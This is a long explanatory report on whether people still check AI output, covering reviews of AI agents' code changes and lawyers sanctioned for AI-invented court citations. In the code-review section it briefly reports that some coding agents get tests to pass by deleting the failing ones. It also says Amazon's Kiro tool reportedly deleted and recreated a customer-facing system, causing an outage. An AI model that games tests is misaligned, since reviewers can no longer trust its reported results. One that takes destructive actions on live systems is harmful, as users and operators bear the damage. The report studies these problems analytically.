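The evidence from 2026 on whether AI is reducing young people's employment is mixed. Fear can affect how people work even if it is exaggerated. If Fahn and colleagues are right, an actual shortage of jobs would also make employers more likely to settle for careless work.

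Visier's figures do not show whether people who fear for their jobs check less. An employer could test this by planting errors in AI drafts before and after it announces redundancies, and comparing how many the same people catch. It would also need to test a similar group of workers whose jobs were not at risk, because people may get better at finding planted errors with practice.

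## Software: more code than reviewers can read

Software developers leave better records of their checking than most workers do. When one developer reviews another's code, the website they use stores the comments, the verdict and the time of each step. Researchers can therefore study what reviewers did as well as what they say they did, but can learn little from these records about how closely anyone read the code.

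### How code review works

A developer usually changes a separate copy of a program and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the shared version. Automated tests run on the new code. Another developer reads the changed lines, leaves comments and either approves the request or asks for revisions. Once merged, the code can reach users. Team members also learn how the program works by reviewing each other's changes, so someone other than the author can repair it.

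AI coding agents can now write code changes and open pull requests themselves. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* points out that one developer can start a dozen agents in a morning, while the capacity to review their work has hardly grown. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's shared code, sells both a coding agent and an automated reviewer.

Automated tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. The guide warns of code that passes every test and is still wrong, for example because it fails to check a user's permissions in a situation the tests don't cover. Some agents also get past failing tests by removing them. To find such mistakes, a reviewer has to know what the code is for and follow it step by step, much as Adams has to read a case to see whether it supports her argument.

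### More output and longer waits

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years. The company collected the data automatically from the tools developers use, such as task lists and code repositories. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Tasks finished per developer | +33.7% |
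| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Median wait for a first review | +156.6% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Monthly incidents, such as outages | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

Comparing each team with itself prevents lasting differences between companies from distorting the results, but it does not show that AI caused the changes. AI use grew throughout the industry in this period, so a team's quarters of highest use will mostly be its most recent ones. Changes caused by layoffs, a new product or better incident recording around the same time would look like effects of AI. Faros also left out any measure without a statistically significant correlation with AI use. It sells software for tracking engineering teams' work,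 so it benefits if managers worry about these numbers.

The incident figures do not fit together. If the number of developers stayed the same, 16% more pull requests and 58% more incidents would mean about 36% more incidents per pull request, far below 243%. Faros may have averaged percentage changes across teams, so a few teams that started with hardly any incidents could dominate the result. The data for each measure may also have come from different companies. The rise in monthly incidents is probably the more reliable figure.

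The 31% rise in merges without review may also be a smaller change than it sounds. Faros does not give the starting level. If the 31% is a rise in the number of such merges, part of it comes from the growth in merges overall. The share of merges that nobody reviewed would then have risen by only about 13%, for example from 10% to 11.3%.

Reviews can take longer even as more code is merged without one, because a pull request can stay in review for days while the reviewer works on something else or waits for the author to revise it. Suppose a team's reviewers can read 90 pull requests a week. At first 100 arrive each week, developers merge ten of them unread, and the reviewers keep up with the rest. Then 120 arrive each week and developers merge 13 unread. The reviewers still read 90, so 17 are left over each week. After five weeks 85 are waiting, and a new one waits almost a week. Merges without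 review have risen by 30% and delays have grown, although nobody reads more slowly or more carefully than before. The delays also give developers a reason to skip review.

The reviews that do happen may have become less thorough. Comments per pull request rose by 25%, but pull requests became 51% larger, so reviewers left roughly 17% fewer comments per changed line. Human comments per line probably fell further, because AI agents now review a quarter of pull requests and tend to comment at length.

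Developers on teams with high AI use completed more tasks and finished 66% more large features. Their gain in merged pull requests was much smaller than the 98% in Faros's 2025 report. Faros suspects that slow reviews now hold developers back, but the two reports cover different samples, so the difference could have another cause. In the tenth of the 2026 data that records releases, teams released software about 11% less often.

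Some of the finished work may not have lasted. The ratio of deleted to added lines of code rose almost tenfold. Developers may have been replacing poor AI code, or clearing out old code they hadn't had time to remove before. None of these figures comes from an experiment that gave AI tools to randomly chosen developers, so they cannot show how much of the extra output is due to AI. Faros also credited output to the developer who produced it, so a developer who finished more tasks by submitting code that takes longer to review would look more productive, while the reviewer would look less productive.

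### Who reviews the agents' code

AI agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in the Faros data. People submitted nearly all of the rest, even if AI had written much of the code. Research on pull requests that agents open themselves often uses AIDev, a public dataset from GitHub. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) used it in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* to see who had commented on pull requests in projects that at least 100 GitHub users had starred.

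| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | AI reviewers only | At least one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| By agents, projects with both kinds | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| By people, projects with both kinds | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

These shares come from the counts in the paper's table, by which 31.09% of the reviewed agent pull requests had both human and AI reviewers. The figure in the paper's text is 40.34%, which would bring the total to 109%.

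The low overall figure in the first row may not mean that people neglect agents' code, because it depends heavily on which projects use agents and how those projects work. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, a human reviewer took part about equally often for both. In the remaining projects, a human reviewer took part in only about 10% of the agents' pull requests.

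The content of people's comments differed more. About a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests told an AI agent to do something, such as fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on pull requests by other people. The remaining comments include brief remarks such as "thanks", so a human comment is weak evidence that anyone checked the code.

A lack of comments is weak evidence that nobody read the code. Duma and colleagues count a pull request as unreviewed if it has no comments, even if someone read it and silently approved it. A developer who studies every line and finds nothing wrong can leave the same record as one who merges the code unread.

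Reading the discussions in full helps only a little. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues inspected 717 agent pull requests by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). Of the 364 that developers had merged, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for revisions or made any. In 7.7% the agent revised its work after feedback, in another 7.7% a reviewer changed the code directly, and the rest were unclear.

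The researchers describe the pull requests they sampled from as human-reviewed, but that pool includes 89% of the closed agent pull requests in their projects. That share is hard to reconcile with the much lower rates of human involvement that Duma and colleagues found. The researchers may have removed only the pull requests reviewed by bots alone and kept others that had no review.

### Do reviewers become more lenient?

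*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 developers who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. It compared the earlier and later halves of each developer's reviews.

Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest did not change. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. The median time from when a pull request was created to when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer before anyone opened them.

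In the same projects, approvals of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approvals of people's fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers therefore did not become more lenient with everyone. Agents' pull requests also did not become smaller, which would have made them easier to approve.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload, because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find fewer faults write fewer comments and approve more. The companies behind the main agents updated them during 2025, so the code may have improved, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality. Planting errors in the code at the start and end of the period could have shown whether reviewers were missing more of them.

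*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports a similar rise in approvals, of 6.1 percentage points, and also finds that the style of individual reviewers' comments drifted. It uses the same dataset, so it does not independently confirm the result.

Another study found a trend towards more checking. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full histories of a different set of GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests that developers merged had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people.

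Both trends could be real. Yu and colleagues studied how experienced reviewers judged code, while the later study counted how much code received any human review. A project could start reviewing every pull request but review each one less thoroughly. The two studies also cover periods that barely overlap.

The count also depends on who qualifies as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for people's pull requests. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. For a company that relies on review by a second person, the developer is closer to an author, having already decided that the task was worth doing and perhaps hoping to finish it.

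### Why reviewers skim, and who pays for review

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues also looked for reasons in what developers write online. They used a language model to sort a random sample of 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads by theme, then built a theory from the results by hand. In their theory, the problem starts when more code arrives than reviewers have time for. Reviewers then skim the code, and long days of reviewing tire them and make them less willing to review well.

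AI code also tends to look tidy and professional, which makes reviewers less careful. Nobody may be able to explain why the agent wrote it that way, so the reviewer has to work out what it was meant to do as well as what it does. Some developers expect the problem to compound, because they learn less about the program when they skim and get worse at judging code when they write less of it.

Other developers wrote that AI's erratic mistakes had made them suspicious and that they now read every line. Under this theory, AI could therefore make review better or worse, depending on the team. The theory is based on opinions, some from companies that sell review tools, and AI may have written some of the posts.

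Reviewers also have less uninterrupted time. Faros found that developers dealt with 67% more pull requests a day when AI use was high. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that ActivTrak, a workforce analytics company, studied 164,000 workers in many kinds of job and found that focused work fell by 9%.

A developer who submits unchecked AI code saves time that a reviewer may have to spend. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review. Of these, 77.8% said the number of pull requests they had to review had grown since AI-written ones became common. Respondents described running the code, asking what the change was for and trying to find out who would maintain it. The developer who submitted the code could have done much of that work before asking for a review.

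Many reviewers try to hand the work back:

- 66.5% want AI-written code to pass its tests before they review it.
- 56.9% want a clear description of the change.
- 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code.
- 19.2% say they apply the same criteria whoever wrote the code.

If reviewers hold to such rules, a developer gains less by skipping the check, because the pull request comes back or waits at the end of the queue. In Huang and colleagues' terms, this raises the worker's cost of a wrong result. It also means a careless colleague can be less productive than they seem on the day the agent finishes.

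Reviewers may be less strict in practice than they say they are in surveys. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, which appears to use the same respondents, Rahman and colleagues found that 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19.4% for a person's change. But they also cite an experiment in which Singh and colleagues told 385 developers that either a person or an AI had written a piece of code. The label had no clear effect on whether the developers accepted it. More complex code led them to accept more incorrect changes, which is worrying if AI makes pull requests larger.

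Some of the harm may fall on careful newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 open-source projects by Afroz and colleagues, which estimated that AI-generated contributions had reduced the rate at which projects merged work from one-time contributors by about 18%. Some of the extra rejections may have kept out bad code. But a maintainer without time to tell careful strangers from careless ones may reject both, much as clients in Cao's model pay both kinds of producer the same price.

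### Conflicting results on acceptance and defects

Researchers disagree about whether reviewers accept agents' code more or less often than people's. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues list several studies that found lower acceptance for agents and one that found higher acceptance for two agents, Claude and Codex. They also list conflicting results on whether agents' pull requests are larger or smaller than people's.

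Differences in timing and in the mix of agents could explain much of the disagreement. In the projects that Yu and colleagues studied, reviewers approved people's code more often than agents' code in January 2025, but by June they approved agents' code more often. In the dataset that Peralta and colleagues sampled, developers merged 71% of the pull requests by OpenAI's Codex but only 54% of those by Devin, another agent. A study with more pull requests from Codex than from Devin would make agents as a whole look more successful.

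Acceptance is also a poor measure of quality. Only 35.7% of the rejections that Peralta and colleagues inspected followed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% had reasons such as a duplicate request or a change of plan, and the rest had no visible reason.

Evidence on defects is more relevant, but there is less of it. Faros found more bugs, and teams reopened 12.6% more tasks after marking them as finished. Its figure for deleted code does not measure how often developers reverted (undid) AI-written changes after merging them, because the deleted lines could be years old. GitHub's guide cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' code was more redundant than people's and created more future maintenance work, but that reviewers felt better about approving it.

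DORA, the research programme on software teams, concluded from surveys in 2025 that strong engineering foundations offer some protection from AI's drawbacks, but Faros AI found the same decline in quality among teams that had performed well before AI. Faros's records of bugs and delays don't depend on developers' impressions, but they cannot rule out other changes that affected strong and weak teams alike.

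### Outages at Amazon

Outages are the errors most likely to be noticed, but even they can be hard to trace to a missing check. In December 2025, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, went down after engineers used Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. The Financial Times reported that the tool caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating a system that customers used, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The tool reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and no second person had to approve its changes.

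Amazon said the disruption affected a single service in one region and blamed a user's mistake in setting access controls, GeekWire reported. The company disputes much of the Financial Times story, including its claim of a second outage. But Amazon confirms that it has since added "mandatory peer review for production access", so that a second person checks before anyone gets access to live systems.

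In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week. One stopped customers from paying or seeing prices for six hours. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document originally listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them.

Amazon says that only one of these incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If so, code review might not have prevented it, because the engineer needed to check the advice before acting on it. Amazon also says its systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

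The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denies this. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that a senior executive told staff the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site.

A sign-off rule like the one reported would make errors easier to trace, because a named senior engineer would be responsible for each change. But it could also create a new queue. If eight junior engineers each make five AI-assisted changes a week and a proper check takes half an hour, two senior engineers sharing the checks would each spend ten hours a week on them. Unless their manager reduced their other work, they would have a reason to skim the changes.

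People can be too quick to blame AI for outages. Amazon had announced about 30,000 job cuts in the months before the March incidents, which may have left fewer people to prevent or repair failures. When Microsoft's email service failed in November 2026, the company said AI agents were not involved. The cause was a bug in a July fix that had gone unnoticed for more than three months, according to Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*.

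### Overload, adaptation or selection

The software evidence best supports the overload explanation. Pull requests have become larger and more numerous, reviewers report more work, and code waits longer for a review. The evidence doesn't include how many hours people spend reading code. A fall in those hours would mean that reviewers had also adapted.

Yu and colleagues found that the same people approved more and commented less over time, which is some evidence of adaptation. But this would be a sensible response if the agents had improved enough. Merges without human review had also fallen by early 2026, which suggests that teams can adapt by checking more, perhaps after seeing what happened when they did not.

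None of these studies shows selection, because none recorded who was hired, promoted or dismissed. Yu and colleagues also left out anyone with fewer than ten reviews, so they could not see whether careful reviewers had given up reviewing. Reviewers do seem to differ. Fifty-two of the 400 never approved an agent's pull request and five approved every one, although this may reflect their roles or the code they received.

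Open-source projects would be a good place to look for selection, because many publicly record who gains the right to merge code. Researchers could take contributors who joined at about the same time, count the bugs later traced to code each had approved, and see who gained merge rights first. The results would show whether people who check code well advance sooner in these projects, but not whether they do in companies, where managers decide on pay and promotion.

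## Law: public penalties for unchecked citations

If penalties can keep professionals checking AI output, they should work for court filings. Anyone with a legal database can show that a cited case does not exist. The lawyer who signed the filing is responsible for it, whereas a software company may never learn which reviewer missed a bug. Judges also usually publish their reasons for penalizing a lawyer.

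### What lawyers have to check

The duty to check citations is older than generative AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments. In July 2024 the American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, explained how its model rules of conduct apply to AI in Formal Opinion 512. It told lawyers to review AI output carefully before using it in court, and told managers to set policies and supervise their staff, according to Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026).

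Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that a lawyer who unknowingly files an invented case has failed in competence and diligence. Continuing to rely on the case after learning it is false breaches the duty of candour, or honesty towards the court. They also warn against spot checks, because an AI draft may cite real cases for several pages before it invents one, and a reader who finds the first pages accurate may relax too soon.

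Opinion 512 allows a lawyer to check less if earlier tests of the tool give a reasonable basis for relying on it. Williams objects that lawyers rarely have such evidence for the task in front of them. A tool that summarises short documents well may still misstate the law in a long argument.

Some courts have added their own rules. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's rules to require filings to verify that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The federal court for northern Texas requires a notice on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court wrote that no filing should contain citations the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". Unlike the Texas rule, the California standard would require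 Burke to read the cases he cites.

### More than 2,000 court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about material that AI invented. It includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Not every entry involves a penalty, because some courts only issue a warning.

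| Date | Decisions listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Williams cites a later total of more than 2,293. The steady rate since December could mean that the problem has stopped accelerating, or that Charlotin can add only so many cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that he was already adding five or six a day in December 2025, when he said the work was "starting to feel a bit too much".

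Of the October total, 1,492 decisions came from the United States. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' cases numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October, plus one without a date. UNC Law Library's account from June gives nearly the same split, with lawyers in about 40% of US cases.

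The number of decisions depends on three things multiplied together:

decisions = filings written with AI × share with an error that the lawyer missed × share of those errors that a court notices and discusses

Only the middle term is about checking, and the other two have grown. Williams cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year, and about 40% of organisations used it in 2026. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

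The annual number of US decisions involving lawyers rose about 26-fold between 2024 and 2026, while the share of lawyers using AI roughly tripled. But the surveys did not count filings. If each user also put AI text into three times as many filings, and courts noticed three times the share of errors, decisions would rise 27-fold without any fall in checking.

Courts have probably become better at noticing errors. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) expresses doubt that better detection explains the rise in cases, because it would also have uncovered many more cases from 2023 and 2024. However, few people have a reason to reread the briefs in a closed case, while in a current case the other side may profit from finding an error. An Illinois court, for example, ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing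 firm, which had discovered the false citations.

Opposing lawyers can also miss out on money if they don't check citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that the court in *Noland* declined to award them any because they had not alerted it to the false citations and seemed to have learned of them only from the court.

Decisions also lag behind the filings they concern. In an Oregon case, the opposing lawyers pointed out false citations in April 2025 and the court ruled in March 2026. Part of the 2026 figure therefore reflects how lawyers checked their work in 2025.

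Self-represented litigants tell us little about professional incentives because they have no legal career to protect. Their growing numbers help explain why the overall total is so large. They brought 11.3% of federal civil cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards, according to *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), although the study does not show that AI caused the increase.

### Why most of the firms are small

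Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases from the database in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half of these were solo practices, another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two were firms with more than 1,000.

The 90% figure does not show that small firms check less. Pfefferkorn describes the US legal profession as "dominated by small and solo practices", so small firms would make up most of the list even if every firm were equally careful. She does not give their share of the profession, which would depend on whether one counts firms or lawyers.

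Pfefferkorn's sample includes 65 solo practices and two of the largest firms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 US lawyers practise alone and 50 large firms have 1,500 lawyers each. A large firm would then be about 60 times as likely as a solo practice to appear in the sample, but a solo lawyer would be about 24 times as likely as a large-firm lawyer to be responsible for an error in it. A fair test of checking would compare errors per filing written with AI across firm sizes, but nobody has those figures.

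Small firms may still find it harder to check citations. Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads, unreliable colleagues and staff, illness and caring duties among the problems lawyers face. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made false AI citations famous, the lawyers struggled to find federal cases through their limited research subscription. A large firm can pay for a better database and for junior lawyers to look up every citation. A partner there might be as careless as Burke but never file a false citation because a colleague removes it first.

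Small firms' mistakes may also be easier to catch. The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. If a small firm sues a large company, the company's lawyers may have enough staff to check every citation. Large firms also do a lot of work, such as drafting contracts, that no judge will read unless there is a dispute. An audit of randomly chosen filings from firms of each size could show whether small firms check citations less carefully or just face closer scrutiny.

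### Why nobody checked

Some court orders include the lawyers' own accounts of how the errors got through. The lawyer in *Noland* wrote his first drafts himself, used ChatGPT to "enhance" them and then looked for errors by running them through other AI platforms, which could share ChatGPT's faults. He did not read the enhanced versions before he filed them. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were false, and the court fined him $10,000. One of the lawyers in *Mata* asked ChatGPT itself whether one of the cases it had invented was real.

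In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used several AI tools to make an outline, and lawyers at a second firm built it into a brief without checking it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. A corrected version still contained about six AI errors. The special master handling the dispute ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 but did not punish any lawyer individually.

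Responsibility for checking citations can also be lost within a firm. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), law graduates without licences wrote the legal arguments in immigration briefs, and the firm's lawyers did not check their citations. This arrangement may let a firm produce more briefs for less money, but the court's order does not show that competition led the firm to adopt it. Lack of time played a part in a Delaware case. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a local lawyer said he had received a brief from two colleagues at the last minute. The judge found that all three had broken professional rules but fined only his colleagues.

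Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes another case that is hard to blame on ignorance. The lawyer was in charge of the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalize the firm. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a lawyer filed invented cases even though the firm had a written rule that someone must independently verify AI output.

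None of these lawyers said they had skipped the check to get more work done. That is weak evidence about their motives, because a judge would probably punish a calculated risk more severely than a misunderstanding.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

The temptation to skip checks depends partly on how long they take. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance with legal analysis. GPT-4, a model from 2023, made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

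In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer tools with 127 law students. The tools were o1-preview, an OpenAI model that plans its answer before giving it, and Vincent, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI.

| | o1-preview | Vincent |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in time, on five of six tasks | 12–28% | 14–37% |
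| Improvement in quality, on four of six tasks | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Invented material found in all the students' work | 11 instances | 3 instances |

These figures come from the version that LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) describes. The published paper puts productivity gains at 50–130% on five of the six tasks. A 37% reduction in time allows only 59% more work per hour, so the largest gains must also reflect better quality. The evidence on whether either tool made the work more accurate was mixed.

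If every student finished, they completed about 254 assignments with each tool. At most one in 23 contained invented material with o1-preview, and at most one in 85 with Vincent, which was about as many as without AI. These are low rates for tools that are now old, but a single invented case in a real brief can lead to a fine. Some of the students might have spent longer checking if they had risked losing a licence.

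A later trial of about 100 law students, by Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, found that using AI early in a task did not weaken later work without it. According to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, students who used AI to summarise the law improved that work by 50–70% and also did better on a later memo that everyone wrote without AI.

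Everyone then revised the memo with AI. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. Schwarcz told Law360 that tiredness and time pressure may have contributed. Chance could also explain part of this pattern, because students who did unusually well the first time would tend to do worse the second time. No group revised the memo without AI, so the trial cannot show how much of the decline AI caused.

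Yuvaraj argues that checking often cancels the benefit of AI, which he calls the verification-value paradox. He acknowledges in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) that this is a hypothesis. In a reply published by Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner objects that Yuvaraj offers no new empirical evidence and that lawyers can use AI for the parts of a case where it helps.

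The trials are evidence against the strongest version of the paradox, because the students still saved time after whatever checking they chose to do. But they might have saved less if they had read every case closely enough to satisfy a court.

Suppose a brief takes ten hours by hand and seven with AI, before any checking, and that it has 27 citations, like the brief in *Lacey*. Burke, who checks nothing, saves the full three hours. If Adams spends two minutes on each citation, checking takes 54 minutes and AI saves her about two hours. If she spends six minutes, checking takes 2.7 hours and AI saves her only 18 minutes. Confirming that a case exists may take two minutes, but reading the passage to see whether it supports the argument can easily take six or more. The paradox is therefore more likely to hold for court briefs than for internal summaries with few citations.

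### How fees change the reward

Whether Burke profits from those hours depends on how the client pays. Suppose both lawyers charge $300 an hour, and Adams spends six minutes on each citation:

| | Adams, who checks | Burke, who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 9.7 | 7 |
| Bill at $300 an hour | $2,910 | $2,100 |
| Earnings per hour with hourly billing | $300 | $300 |
| Earnings per hour with a fixed fee of $2,910 | $300 | About $416 |

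Adams bills by the hour, so checking costs her nothing if the client accepts the bill, and it increases her income if she does not have enough work to fill her day. Opinion 512 allows lawyers to charge for time spent reviewing an AI draft. Burke charges a fixed fee, so he gains from every hour he saves.

Pressure to reduce bills can make hourly billing work more like a fixed fee. Clients keep asking when AI will cut their legal bills by 20%, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2026). If Adams's client insisted on 20% off the $3,000 the brief would have cost by hand, Adams could charge for only eight hours. Drafting would take seven of them, so the client would pay for only one of her 2.7 hours of checking. She could do the other 1.7 hours unpaid or check less.

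Many plaintiffs' lawyers in the United States take a share of whatever the client wins, so they benefit from the time they save. This could help explain why plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible for more than half of Pfefferkorn's cases, but so could weaker support or closer scrutiny. Fees do not explain *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), in which a government lawyer who was not billing a client filed AI-written quotations without checking them. No study appears to have compared how carefully lawyers check under different kinds of fee.

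### Do penalties keep lawyers checking?

Cao supports the claim that sanctions keep lawyers checking with a sanctions order and a court rule from 2023, before most of the growth in recorded cases. These show that courts punish false citations, but not that most lawyers now check their citations.

The usual fine is too small to make checking worthwhile by itself. Vaquill AI found a payment of more than $1 in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and the median payment was $3,000. At $300 an hour, Adams's 2.7 hours of checking are worth $810. If one unchecked brief in twenty contains a serious error, as assumed before, Burke would expect to lose only $150 per brief in fines, even if courts caught every error and imposed a $3,000 fine each time.

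For checking to pay, a traced error would have to cost a lawyer $16,200 if courts traced every error, or $162,000 if they traced one in ten. The largest US amount in the database is $110,204, which was divided between two lawyers and was mostly for the other side's legal fees. So if penalties do keep lawyers checking, it must be mainly because they fear losing clients or their licence. Many lawyers also check because they think it is part of doing the job properly.

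Judges have also concluded that small fines do not work. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), a federal appeals court wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate" and fined two lawyers $15,000 each, on top of the other side's legal fees. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a partner used ChatGPT without checking its output, and two other lawyers signed the filings. The judge removed all three from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar, but did not fine them.

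About a fifth of the 587 entries, or 116 decisions in more than three years, involve a professional sanction. New York alone has over 193,000 resident lawyers. Too few lawyers lose their licences to change much about who practises law, so penalties would have to work mostly by making other lawyers more careful.

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls hoping in 2023 that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. The hundreds of later cases show that many lawyers were not deterred, but not how many were. Cohen-Sasson's figures imply that plaintiffs with lawyers bring more than 120,000 federal civil cases a year, and one case can involve many filings. The 361 decisions are few by comparison, which could mean that most lawyers are checking their citations or that most errors go unnoticed.

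A survey of 380 Indian law students offers weak evidence that bad experiences lead people to check. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports that students who had come across false AI citations several times rated how often they checked at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. But students who check more often will also find more false citations, so the checking may have come first.

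Penalties may also encourage lawyers to check only that a case exists, because a court can easily prove when one does not. Most of the cases cited in *Noland* were real, but the quotations were false. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), every case was real, but the lawyer had invented quotations and misstated what two of the courts had decided. *Is this Citation on Point?* warns that confirming a case exists may miss errors about what it supports. Williams describes a test in which automated checkers reliably found invented cases but not misdescribed ones, and the tool that found the most errors flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

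The size of a penalty often depends on what a lawyer does after the error is discovered. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. In *Lnu*, the court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, mainly because they had not been honest about using AI. Linking penalties to candour gives lawyers a reason to admit mistakes quickly, which helps courts trace them, but it also makes it less risky for a lawyer who is ready to apologise to leave citations unchecked.

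### Repeat offenders and careers

Five lawyers accounted for 12 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases. One of them appeared in four cases within 30 days, perhaps because he had filed all the documents before any court punished him. *Coomer v. Lindell* is clearer evidence that a penalty can fail to deter. In July 2025 the judge fined the lead lawyer and his firm $3,000 over nearly 30 defective citations. In May 2026 the judge fined them another $5,000 for a new false description of a case and doubted that human error alone explained it.

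The two lawyers in *Whiting* had also been disciplined before. One had received a public censure in 2017 for a lack of candour, and a different court had suspended the second for five years for lying to it. These histories fit the first condition for selection, that some people are consistently more careful than others, but a few notorious lawyers are not evidence about the profession as a whole.

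The consequences can be serious for lawyers who are caught. Colorado suspended one for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. The judge in *Withers* barred two lawyers from appearing in his district for two years. The government lawyer in *Fivehouse* received a public reprimand but no fine, because the court considered the professional consequences he had already suffered. Charlotin told AFP (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026) that some lawyers still win their cases despite the false citations, although their credibility is "in tatters".

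Nobody appears to have followed these lawyers long enough to see whether they lost clients, income or a chance of partnership. Such a study would still miss lawyers like Burke, who skip the check and never appear in the database. Their careers matter more for selection, because there may be many more of them.

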